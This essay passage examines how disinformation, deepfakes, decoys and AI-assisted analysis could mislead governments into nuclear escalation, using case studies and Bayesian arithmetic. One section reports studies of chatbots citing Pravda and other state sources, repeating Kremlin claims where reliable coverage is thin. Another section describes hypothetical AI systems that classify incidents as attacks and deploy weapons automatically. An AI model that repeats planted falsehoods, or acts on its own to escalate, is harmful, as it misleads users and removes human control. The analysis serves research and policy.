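*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reached a very different figure. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited Pravda sites, mostly with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed, and four used them to support a falsehood. Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers blamed "data voids" rather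 than successful manipulation, meaning topics on which a search finds little but unreliable sources. They also criticised NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions and not publishing the full set.

The choice of questions cannot explain the whole gap, because five of the 13 came from NewsGuard's own report. Those five produced 160 answers, so even if all 21 failures had been among them, the failure rate would have been 13%, well below 33%. Differences in the chatbots tested, the dates and the scoring may explain the rest. With so few questions, neither figure is a reliable estimate of what users normally see.

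Later work suggests that Pravda matters less than it had seemed and retrieval matters more. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* counts only 44 Pravda citations among the 4,531 hostile ones. Openly Russian state media and institutions supplied far more. They appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids are not the full explanation either. Most of the answers were factual, though the assistants rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state.

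Current models still do badly where reliable coverage really is missing. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. Both models repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of those answers, and Claude in 28%. One claim was that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says is false. When asked about it, Mistral said in one answer that Russia had taken the village and in another that it found no evidence of this. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation.

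GDI chose these topics because they were voids, so 70% is not the error rate for ordinary questions. It may be closer to the rate in the first hours of a crisis, when the only account of an event at a remote base could come from one side's defence ministry. An adversary could then mislead a model just by publishing first, without having to poison it.

### From ships and chatbots to nuclear warning

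No adversary is publicly known to have deceived a nuclear warning system by any of these methods. Tactical warning looks fairly well protected because its satellites and radars do not take data from public websites, and an attacker would have to forge the heat of a rocket and then a matching radar track, at the right time and place. Isolated failures have caused false alarms, but deliberate forgery across several sensors remains hypothetical.

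Strategic warning is more exposed, because analysts judge preparations partly from ship movements, official statements and news. Public ship-tracking sites pass AIS data to other providers and subscription services, so a forged track could reach an intelligence agency through a reputable supplier. A news article based on the same track could then look like independent confirmation.

### When successful deception harms the deceiver

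A deceiver who controls what the other side sees still can't control how it responds. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told FBI interrogators that he had kept UN inspectors out mainly because he feared revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran. The doubt he maintained to deter Iran helped bring about the 2003 invasion by the United States, which cited weapons that Iraq no longer had.

The same could happen with mobile missiles. Suppose a country with 20 launchers fears a first strike and sends out 20 decoys with them, hoping to look too strong to attack. The rival's software mistakes the decoys for real launchers and counts 40 leaving their bases overnight. Like the classifier that had no label for "dispersal for safety", it reports preparation for war. The country wanted to show that it could retaliate, but the decoys make it look as if it is about to attack, which gives its rival a reason to strike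 first.

A public forgery can also reach people it was not meant for. The Danish naval analyst Anders Puck Nielsen told Euronews (2021) that he suspected the false voyage to Sevastopol was a message to the British and Dutch crews that someone was watching and ready for them. If so, it was risky, because a Russian commander who did not know about the forgery could have treated it as a real approach, and London could have taken it for an attempt to justify an attack on the ship. Admitting the forgery might not calm anyone, since a government that has just confessed to deception is hard to believe.

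### Geist's case for fog, and what it hides

Deception may nevertheless make a nuclear first strike less likely. Analysts have worried that AI will track mobile launchers and submarines so well that an attacker could destroy them all at once. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND policy researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it does not make retaliatory forces vulnerable. He expects AI to help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches. He describes "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in a review of the book, explains are whole systems of deception that combine deepfakes, signal spoofing and radar deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the argument that nuclear deterrence can hold if these machines prevent an attacker from seeing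 the battlefield clearly.

An attacker who can hit 40 targets and knows where a rival's 20 launchers are can destroy them all. If the rival adds 80 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from the real launchers, the same 40 shots would destroy eight real launchers on average, and the chance of destroying all 20 would be less than one in a billion. An attacker who expects a dozen launchers to survive has little reason to attack. The defender can also wait out an uncertain warning with less risk.

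The calculation assumes that the decoys stay convincing. If better sensors or a leak let the attacker rule out most of them, the defender might keep relying on protection it no longer had. The calculation also covers only where the weapons are, but in a crisis the rival needs to know what they are doing, and the same deception makes it harder to offer reassurance. A government that recalls its launchers to base can't easily prove it if its rival has learned that half the launchers it sees are fake and that it can't see some of the real ones. In 1962, Soviet crews could show that missiles were leaving Cuba by uncovering them on ships' decks for American aircraft to photograph, because the Americans trusted their photographs.

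Geist's argument is therefore stronger for protecting forces than for ending a crisis. A state could try to do both by hiding its launchers' locations while showing clearly that it has not fuelled missiles, moved warheads or put bombers on alert. It would have to limit its deception to the launchers' positions, because if it also forged signs of its intentions, its rival would have little reason to trust the reassuring ones.

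## Can fabricated media and false reports mislead a government?

Publishing a false video or news story doesn't require the equipment or knowledge of the receiver needed to forge a radar echo or a ship's broadcast. Officials may see the false report within minutes on their own phones. Some of this material is invented text, and some consists of deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to pass as real.

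Fabricated media and false reports could affect a nuclear decision in four ways. A leader may see them directly. Analysts who study published material may use them in their reports. They may anger the public so much that a leader has fewer acceptable choices. Fakes may also become so common that officials stop believing true reports.

### How false material could reach a leader

A leader who sees a fake directly may react before any analyst has checked it. In the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Erin Dumbacher (2025) notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Impostors can also contact officials individually. In 2025 somebody imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, in messages to officials, including three foreign ministers. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes, nuclear weapons* cites the episode as a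 sign of how convincing such fakes have become, although an American official said at the time that the attempts were crude and had failed.

A fake that reaches leaders through analysts arrives more slowly, but it can gain authority on the way. Dumbacher writes that if the American warning system detected a threat, officials would check it against secret and public sources, including foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. An analyst who cannot confirm a clip of missile launchers leaving a base might write that "social media reporting indicates movement". That sentence would be accurate, but a leader who reads it in an official briefing may give it more weight than the clip deserves.

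Public anger can limit a leader's choices even when the leader knows the truth. In July 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador, so that each side seemed to have insulted the other, and gave it to the press. Crowds in Paris called for war, and France declared it six days later. The French government had its ambassador's account of the meeting, so Bismarck could inflame the crisis without deceiving the government about what had happened. Historians dispute how much the telegram mattered, since some French ministers already wanted to fight.

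Fabricated media can mislead a government in a fourth way, even if no one believes it. Officials who have seen dozens of false videos may dismiss a real one, including one that would have calmed them.

A third state or a non-state group could use fakes to make an attack seem imminent to one or both of two nuclear rivals and tempt them to strike first, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) observed that nearly any actor in a conflict could now generate realistic audio and video of an opponent's leaders. Nuclear-armed governments also spread falsehoods, as Russia did in October 2022 with the "dirty bomb" claim that Drollette (2026) mentions in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*.

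### Why Dumbacher and Lin expect AI to make this worse

Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the U.S. president can order a nuclear strike, even a first strike, without consulting anyone. With only minutes to judge a warning, a president who had seen a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an offensive, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an ally. Policymakers may also trust what they see on their own devices more than an intelligence assessment. Dumbacher concludes that accuracy should come before speed, since the United States could still retaliate after absorbing an attack.

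This is a good argument that a fake could reach a president, but there is less evidence that a president would act on it. The two actual deepfakes Dumbacher cites, of the Ukrainian and Russian presidents, targeted soldiers and civilians, and neither led to a publicly known military decision.

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, worries more about the volume of fakes than about any single one. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, a March 2026 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he writes that language models let more people spread falsehoods because they generate new text in enormous quantities and require far less expertise than older methods. Lin argues that because analysts have to treat each plausible lead as potentially meaningful, this volume overloads them, shortens the time for decisions and makes clear-headed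 judgement harder. He illustrates this with three hypothetical crises: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one that begins with a NATO exercise in Europe.

Fakes can overload a team that checks video clips even if the team correctly rejects every fake. Suppose the team can check 40 clips an hour and normally receives 30. In a crisis, an adversary's fakes raise the number to 120 an hour. After three hours, 240 clips are waiting, and a genuine clip that arrives then will wait six hours for its turn. The team could check the most alarming clips first, but the adversary could respond by making its fakes more alarming.

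Lin also claims that synthetic content often influences early assessments, crisis briefings and political narratives more than traditional intelligence does. This claim goes beyond the known cases, in which fakes have mostly reached the public and only occasionally an official.

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that accurate information can mislead too. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on "psychic numbing", the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of people who suffer. The article describes a survey experiment, published in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran. The United States could win, but a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Of the participants told that the strike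 would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6% of those told that it would kill 2 million.

When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for some nuclear strike rose to 40% because the smaller one looked moderate by comparison. Slovic and Lin infer that better information from AI cannot by itself ensure that leaders give the deaths proper weight. The experiment did not involve AI. Its participants were not leaders under real pressure, so it bears most directly on public opinion. If nearly a third of respondents would support a nuclear strike to shorten a war that their country could win anyway, a fabricated atrocity could plausibly push the figure higher.

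### The false story that drew a nuclear warning

The clearest case of a false report reaching a senior official in a nuclear-armed state involved an invented news story, not a deepfake. On 20 December 2016 the website AWD News published a story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. The story attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left the post in May.

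Three days later Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". As defence minister, he was a member of the National Command Authority, which controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter the next day that Yaalon had never made the statement, and the exchange went no further.

The false belief lasted in public for about a day and ended because Israel, the supposed aggressor, denied the story. Pakistan had diplomats and an intelligence service that could have checked the report, and a web search would have exposed the wrong name, but the minister posted his warning anyway. His post was much less serious than a nuclear alert, and there is no public sign that Pakistan moved any weapons. The two countries were not in a crisis. If they had been, Israel would have had to decide whether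 the warning was a mistake or a real threat.

### The Zelensky and Putin deepfakes

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. In it, he appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. The head looked too large for the body and the voice sounded wrong. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear. Zelensky quickly posted a genuine video to deny it, and Facebook removed copies the same day. Many people shared the fake, but there is no public record of a unit surrendering because of it.

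A fake address by Vladimir Putin on 5 June 2023 had a more plausible setting. Hackers broadcast it on radio and television in Russian regions near Ukraine, where there had been cross-border raids in the preceding weeks. The voice announced a Ukrainian invasion, martial law in three border regions and a general mobilisation, and told residents to evacuate. Dumbacher writes that the fake led people to believe the mobilisation was real, though nobody has established how many. Mir, one of the radio stations, said the interruption lasted a little under 40 minutes. The Kremlin's spokesman then said Putin had given no such address.

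In both cases the leader's own side exposed the fake, and the audience had reason to believe the denial. An adversary would have less reason to believe one. Suppose a video showed Putin ordering an attack on a NATO country. The Kremlin would deny a fake video, but it would also deny a real one if it wanted the attack to be a surprise. NATO governments would have to look for other evidence, such as the movements of Russian forces, which might be ambiguous in a crisis.

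### False images from the wars with Iran

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a video that appeared to show an Israeli F-35 fighter being shot down got about 21 million views on TikTok. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, traced it to a flight simulator. An AI-made picture of another downed F-35 had obvious errors of scale, with people as large as nearby vehicles. View counts do not measure how many people believed these fakes or for how long.

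More fakes appeared in the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran. In *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, describes AI-made videos of smoke pouring from a high-rise in Bahrain and rockets striking central Tel Aviv. It attributes most of the videos to networks linked to the Iranian government and says Russian and Chinese outlets helped spread them. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* counts more than 110 synthetic videos that Iran aimed at Western audiences that spring. In late March, EDMO's *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026) preliminarily assessed that the war had been the main topic of disinformation in Europe in the preceding weeks.

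False satellite images also circulated during these wars. They may be a greater problem for analysts than fake battle videos, because analysts use satellite images to check other claims, as Bergman did with the false warship tracks. A government with its own satellites can photograph the place again, but those that rely on commercial or public images have fewer ways to check, as do the journalists whose reports officials read.

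Fakes had limited success in deceiving governments in these wars, as far as the public record shows. There is no sign that any government attacked, or put nuclear forces on alert, because of one. The United States and Israel conducted intense surveillance in both wars and had their own evidence of what their strikes and Iran's had hit. Fakes might do more harm in a crisis where neither side could observe events so closely.

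### When officials disbelieve what is true

Iran may have gained something even from fakes that nobody believed. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* argues that Iran circulated obviously synthetic material so that it could more easily dismiss genuine footage. According to the monitoring group NetBlocks, internet connectivity in Iran had fallen to about 1% of its normal level by early March 2026, so there was less genuine footage for comparison. Such a plan would have served Iran's interests, but the fakes' poor quality alone doesn't prove it, since they may simply have been cheap to make.

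The "liar's dividend" is researchers' term for the advantage a liar gains from general doubt. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* cites Trump's baseless 2024 claim that his opponents had used AI to create images of large crowds at their rallies. A government could similarly dismiss genuine photographs of its missile launchers, and other governments could find it harder to persuade their allies and publics that the photographs were real.

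In August 2026 the American admiral Frank Bradley warned that commanders were losing confidence in digital information. His warning does not measure how far confidence has fallen, and some loss may be useful, since a commander who doubts a video is less likely to act on a fake. But doubt is dangerous when people apply it unevenly. Given the habit Jervis described, an official who expects an attack may dismiss as fake a video of bombers returning to base but accept one of bombers taking off.

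Mistaking real information for fake can also cause inadvertent escalation. Suppose a leader warns on television that an attack on a certain command bunker would bring a nuclear response. If the adversary's officials think the speech is a deepfake, they may bomb the bunker without understanding the risk. The leader, who knows the warning was public, may conclude that they ignored it on purpose.

### Would secret sources expose a fake in time?

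Sceptics can reply that nuclear-armed governments don't have to rely on what they see online, because they have satellites, radar, intercepted messages and spies. They can also point out that the known deepfakes were debunked within hours. Wilde (2025) argues in *Pyrite or Panic?* that institutions defend against deepfakes better than digital tools do. On this view, a good procedure for checking reports matters more than software that detects fakes or marks genuine recordings.

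A false alarm in Hawaii supports sceptics who doubt that fabricated media could mislead a government. On 13 January 2018, an employee of the state's emergency agency mistakenly sent residents' phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency confirmed with the US military within about three minutes that there had been no launch, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. Officials with access to the sensors could learn the truth long before the public did. They could check a deepfake of a missile launch in the same way, because it would not produce heat for a satellite to detect.

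The quick exposure of known fakes is weaker evidence, because the public learns that something was fake only after someone exposes it. If a fabricated recording misled an intelligence agency for a week, the agency would probably keep the mistake secret. The known cases therefore tend to be fakes that failed, and nobody can say how many successful ones are missing. The Pakistani case also shows that an official with access to secret sources may respond without consulting them first.

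Secret sources are less useful for checking a leader's intentions, because satellites cannot photograph them. A fake speech or a fake recording of a private order is false evidence of those intentions. Intercepted messages might contradict it, but an agency that found no other trace of the order could not be sure whether the order was never given or the agency had missed it.

Even when a president has only minutes to decide, the sceptics' reply is convincing for a fake on its own. A president who saw a video of a launch while satellites and radar showed nothing would have little reason to fire. The reply is weaker if a technical fault produces a false alarm at the same time. During a crisis with a constant flow of fakes, any false alarm would probably arrive soon after several of them. A president who had spent the morning watching apparent preparations for war would then be more likely to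 believe the alarm. Exposing the fakes could take longer than the president had to decide, and the president might miss even a prompt correction amid everything else.

Indian and Pakistani leaders depend mostly on strategic warning, and the information behind that warning could include fabrications like those of May 2025. They would have hours or days to expose a fake, but one that went undetected could influence their decision before any missile was launched.

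## How much should a warning change a leader's belief, and how does a false one lead to escalation?

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives how much an alarm or any other evidence should change a leader's belief. It also explains how a forged report and a faulty sensor can together convince a leader when neither would alone.

### Bayes' rule applied to an alarm

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A 20% chance of attack means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. When new evidence arrives:

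odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if an attack is under way, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should not change a leader's belief. The ratio accounts for both errors a sensor can make, which *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls missed signals and false alerts.

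Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the occasions when there is no attack, and that before the alarm the leader puts the chance of attack at 1 in 100,000. The alarm's likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99,999 by 990 gives odds of about 1 to 101, or a probability of about 1%.

Counting cases shows why this probability is so low even with a good sensor. In 100 million occasions there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms on the occasions without an attack. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms. A leader who hears only that the sensor is "99% reliable" could easily think that an alarm makes an attack 99% likely.

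| Belief before | Evidence | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One alarm | About 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Alarms from two independent sensors | About 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two alarms, but the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarms half the time | About 2% |
| 1 in 100 | One alarm | About 91% |

A warning from a second, independent sensor multiplies the odds by 990 again and raises the probability of an attack to 91%. But if the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, its likelihood ratio is only 0.99 / 0.5, or about 2, and the probability is about 2%. Two classifiers trained on the same simulated attacks could fail together in this way, and so could two sensors that an adversary has learned to spoof at once. In either case, an officer could accurately tell a leader that "two sources confirm the launch."

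### How false reports multiply a sensor's error

In the last row of the table, false reports have raised the leader's belief to 1 in 100 before any alarm. The reports don't have to be very convincing to do this. Ten reports, each only twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming, would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the belief from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. This is correct if the reports are independent. If all ten repeat one forged video, they should count as one report and raise the belief to only about 1 in 50,000. A later alarm should then raise it to only about 2%.

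Either the reports or the alarm alone would leave the leader's belief at about 1%. Together they raise it to 91%, because Bayes' rule multiplies their effects on the odds. A forger would therefore only need to keep the leader's suspicion high until a warning sensor has an ordinary fault, without tampering with the sensor or knowing when it will fail.

Leaders can't avoid this by relying only on the sensors, since a real crisis does make an attack more likely, and a leader who kept to the peacetime figure might dismiss a real warning. No one can measure the right starting figure, either. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats it as a degree of belief and cautions that such numbers may be fuzzy when little evidence supports them. If the leader in the example had started at 1 in a million, two independent alarms would have given about 50%, not 91%. An adviser would therefore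 do better to report a range than a single percentage.

Warning procedures have combined tension and sensor data in much this way. *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair on NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. Blair says NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. A tense week and a false alarm from one sensor system could therefore have been enough to justify that confidence.

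In the example, counting tension as a second sensor is reasonable only if the tension justifies a belief of about 1 in 100. If it justifies 1 in 10,000, the alarm should raise the leader's belief to only about 9%. The rule also assumes that the strategic intelligence is true.

Blair gives a more worrying account, in which one sensor could be enough in a crisis and officers would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. From 1977 to 1983, the American system produced between 43 and 255 "missile display conferences" a year, the first level of review for a possible launch. At those rates, a 13-day crisis would include roughly two to nine conferences. Reviewers typically resolved such signals within minutes, but Barrett and colleagues treat any that remained unresolved in a crisis as a serious indication of attack. They assume that the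 procedures have stayed much the same since about 1975, which outsiders cannot confirm.

### When is the evidence strong enough to strike?

How likely an attack must be before a leader should strike depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an attack is coming, F the loss from striking when none is, and M the added loss from waiting when one is. Striking risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and waiting risks p × M. A leader who wants to minimise the expected loss should strike only if:

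p > F / (F + M)

M includes only what an earlier strike would have saved, such as missiles in their silos or the ability to give orders. Much of the damage from an attack would happen whether or not the victim fired first, so M excludes that damage. F is enormous because it includes a nuclear war that would otherwise not have happened.

If F is set at 100 for illustration, M might be 1 for a country whose submarines would survive an attack, because it loses little by waiting. The threshold is then 99%. If the country's few launchers would probably be destroyed, M might be 50, and the threshold falls to 67%. If two leaders both think an attack is 91% likely, then under the formula the one with survivable forces should wait and the one with vulnerable forces should strike.

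The same condition determines how strong the evidence must be. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* recommends a likelihood-ratio test for such decisions, in which a state acts only if the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds a threshold. For the country with vulnerable launchers, the threshold is about 200,000 when the prior belief in an attack is 1 in 100,000. One alarm has a ratio of 990, which is far below it. If false reports have raised the prior to 1 in 100, the threshold drops to 198 and the same alarm exceeds it. With survivable forces, the threshold at that prior would be 9,900, and the alarm would still fall short.

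False beliefs can also lower F. A leader who thinks war is 80% likely even without a strike, as in the situation Jervis described, may put the harm of a mistaken strike at 20 instead of 100. With M at 50, the threshold then falls from 67% to 29%.

No leader is likely to do this arithmetic in a crisis, and nobody can put trustworthy numbers on F and M. Official terms are even less precise. According to War on the Rocks, the American option to launch under attack applies when sensor data indicate "medium or high confidence" of a threat, but a medium-confidence warning could fall well below any sensible threshold. The formula also leaves out the option to wait for more evidence if there is time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* examines an earlier version of that choice, in which an analyst must decide whether to alert a leader now or learn more first.

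### How a precaution becomes evidence of attack

Lesser steps are justified at much lower probabilities of attack. If being unprepared for a real attack is 200 times as bad as a needless alert, a leader should order an alert whenever the chance of attack exceeds about 0.5%. In the example, the chance after one alarm is 1%. A leader who correctly thinks the alarm is probably false could therefore still have good reason to disperse bombers and missile launchers.

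The rival's satellites then photograph a real dispersal. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) explains the danger with a Cold War theory by the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to the security dilemma, the "fog of war" and offensive military doctrine.

The security dilemma arises when measures that make one state safer make another less safe. The second state's response then looks aggressive to the first, for the reasons Jervis gave. The fog of war, or confusion about events and reports in a conflict, makes it harder to tell defence from attack and strengthens the fear of surprise. Under an offensive doctrine, a state also plans to strike early, often at command posts and air defences that its adversary needs for both conventional and nuclear forces.

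Johnson argues that AI worsens all three without changing the basic reasons states escalate. He adapts the strategist Herman Kahn's picture of escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from minor crises to all-out nuclear war. He suggests that AI adds rungs and shortcuts, and that rivals haven't agreed where these belong on the ladder. A government might see following a rival's missile submarine with autonomous drones as routine surveillance, while the rival sees it as preparation to sink the submarine. A third party could also exploit such disagreements by attacking a state's nuclear command network under a false flag, which could make the victim think its main rival was about to strike.

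An alert can also make the other side's warning system more prone to error. Russian sources cited by Barrett and colleagues suggest that when Russian forces are on high alert, operators can transmit a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, though possibly with stricter criteria and longer tracking. In the illustrative figures, a false alarm occurs about once in a million occasions if two independent sensors must both give an alarm, but about once in 500 if either is enough. Stricter radar criteria would reduce the difference, but one side's alert could still make a false alarm on the other side more likely when that side's leaders were most inclined to believe it.

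### Less time to find the mistake

False warnings usually weaken with time, as the predicted missiles fail to appear on radar or an engineer finds a fault, but a deadline can force a decision before this happens. In Barrett and colleagues' model, an American president has between 0 and 5.5 minutes to decide whether to launch after signs of a nearby submarine attack, and a Russian president has at most one minute. Routine warnings in the model take an average of between one and six minutes to resolve, so a president could decide before a false warning is corrected.

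Manpreet Sethi, an Indian nuclear-policy scholar, thinks slowing down is usually wiser in a nuclear crisis. Her paper *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026) gives the example of President Kennedy, who chose a naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 because it gave both sides time for a political solution. She accepts that AI can gather and analyse data faster, which can leave leaders more time. But the same speed can also raise the tempo of the fighting and pressure leaders to decide sooner. Whether a leader gains time depends partly on how each side uses the minutes it saves. If commanders use them to attack earlier, the other side's leaders have less time than before.

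Public pressure can also shorten deliberation. Johnson warns that leaders who follow social media closely may mistake a disinformation campaign for public opinion, and that a leader who has made public threats finds it hard to back down. His example is 2017, when President Trump's war of words with Kim Jong Un made it harder for Kim to back down.

Whether a false warning leads to escalation also depends on how a state authorises a launch. SIPRI notes that one leader can decide alone in France, Russia and the United States, whereas China may require a collective decision. It suggests that requiring several people to approve at critical points could reduce the risk from technical failures and from bias. Involving more people takes more time, but each of them could ask whether the two confirming sources are independent.

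### Conventional strikes and the fear of losing weapons

A conventional attack on an entangled system can look like the start of a nuclear one. Blinding a radar used for both conventional and nuclear operations removes a sensor that could have shown that no missiles were coming. Under crisis rules like those Blair described, officers would also count its loss as a sign of attack. According to a Russian source cited by Barrett and colleagues, Russia could consider a first strike in a crisis after an attack on key parts of its early-warning or command systems.

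Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, according to SIPRI. Under its revised 2024 nuclear doctrine, Russia could use nuclear weapons in response to aerospace attacks, including those with drones, aircraft or missiles. It did not do so after the Ukrainian strikes, which suggests that damage to these systems does not necessarily lead to a nuclear launch. But Ukraine has no nuclear missiles to launch after the drones. If the United States had hit the same radar, Moscow would have had more reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow.

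SIPRI's analysis focuses on two uses of AI outside nuclear systems: decision support, and autonomy in weapons and sensors with "counterforce potential". These weapons and sensors could help destroy an adversary's military forces, including the nuclear weapons it would need to retaliate. A state that has them may become bolder, while the state they threaten may feel pressure to launch its nuclear weapons before it loses them. The pressure is greater for states with small forces, such as India, North Korea and Pakistan. Such a state might also widen the conditions under which it would use nuclear weapons, which gives its rivals more red lines to misunderstand.

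Sethi describes four pathways by which military AI could undermine deterrence, and each affects some part of the strike decision:

- AI could make a state fear that an attacker can find and destroy its retaliatory forces. This raises M, the loss it expects from waiting.
- AI could weaken confidence in nuclear command, through cyberattacks or through deepfakes of a leader's threats. A state that fears losing its communications also has more to lose by waiting, while a convincing fake raises p.
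- Faster operations could leave leaders less time to correct p before they act.
- Belief in AI's power could make one side overconfident and the other desperate. A government that expects to escape retaliation underestimates F, while a weaker rival may plan to use nuclear weapons early.

As part of the second pathway, Sethi warns that an adversary could break the encryption protecting launch codes. That threat depends on quantum computers, which are a separate technology from AI.

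There is good reason to doubt that AI will make nuclear forces as vulnerable as some states fear. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that an attacker who finds a mobile launcher must still send its location to a weapon and wait for the weapon to arrive, and the launcher may move in the meantime. The attacker would also have to succeed against nearly every launcher at once. Johnson answers that escalation depends less on whether such an attack would work than on whether the threatened side thinks it would.

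Sales claims may encourage that belief. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Ambient, a product of the American company Rhombus Power, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were correct. That 78% success rate is little evidence that it could warn of a missile launch. A program that predicted "no nuclear attack today" every day would have been right every day since 1945, but it could never warn of an attack. The article links such software to "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable missiles before they are fired. A state that expects such an operation has a reason to fire sooner.

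### Two AI-assisted sides reacting to each other

When both sides use software to watch each other, each can mistake the effects of its own actions for evidence of the other's plans. Suppose each government starts out believing there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other is about to attack, and its software treats every increase in the rival's readiness as ten times more likely if an attack is coming than if one isn't. One side has a false alarm and raises its alert level. The other side's estimate rises to 1%, so it raises its alert level too, and the first side's estimate also rises to 1%. After a second round both estimates are 9%, and after a third they are 50%, although neither government has planned to attack.

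The factor of ten is wrong because a frightened rival would almost certainly respond to an alert whether or not it had planned to attack. Its response therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the estimate. Software that records the rival's movements but not those of its own side cannot make this correction. Human analysts make the same error, but software could complete the three rounds in hours, before diplomats had explained the first alert.

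Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagines such a spiral in a "2030 Flash War". A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. China's AI system classifies the collision as deliberate and recommends sending drones and mobilising missile defences. Taiwan's system classifies these moves as aggression and automatically deploys coastal missiles. Within 48 hours the conflict escalates to a limited nuclear exchange. In a second scenario, an American ship's AI mistakes Chinese reconnaissance drones for an attack and destroys several, and China carries out a nuclear demonstration before its operators fully understand what is happening.

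These stories show how a spiral could unfold but are not evidence that one would. Johnson's conclusions depend on his assumptions that machines deploy weapons automatically and that diplomacy is pushed aside. The second scenario also requires China to let a nuclear decision proceed faster than its operators can follow, contrary to its public commitment to human control. A short story captures much less of the nuclear command system than a simulation does, and Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no current model or simulation can capture the whole system in a real crisis.

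Current practice makes a slower spiral more plausible, one in which people make the decisions and software supplies the assessments. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that putting AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to other uses, including intelligence analysis and planning. Those uses would produce the estimates in the three-round example.

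### What each side believes about the other's automation

Leaders also respond to what they think the other side has automated, which they usually can't check. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and members of the public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear attack if NATO countries came to its aid. They found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A human leader might not carry out a threat that would bring nuclear retaliation, but an automated system would carry it out anyway.

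The public survey in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recruited 800 British citizens in September 2023, and about half read each version of the threat. Because the crisis was imaginary, they could take the automation for granted. A real government would have to decide whether to believe the claim that the system was automated, and it might abandon an ally needlessly if it believed a false claim or trigger the system if it dismissed a true one.

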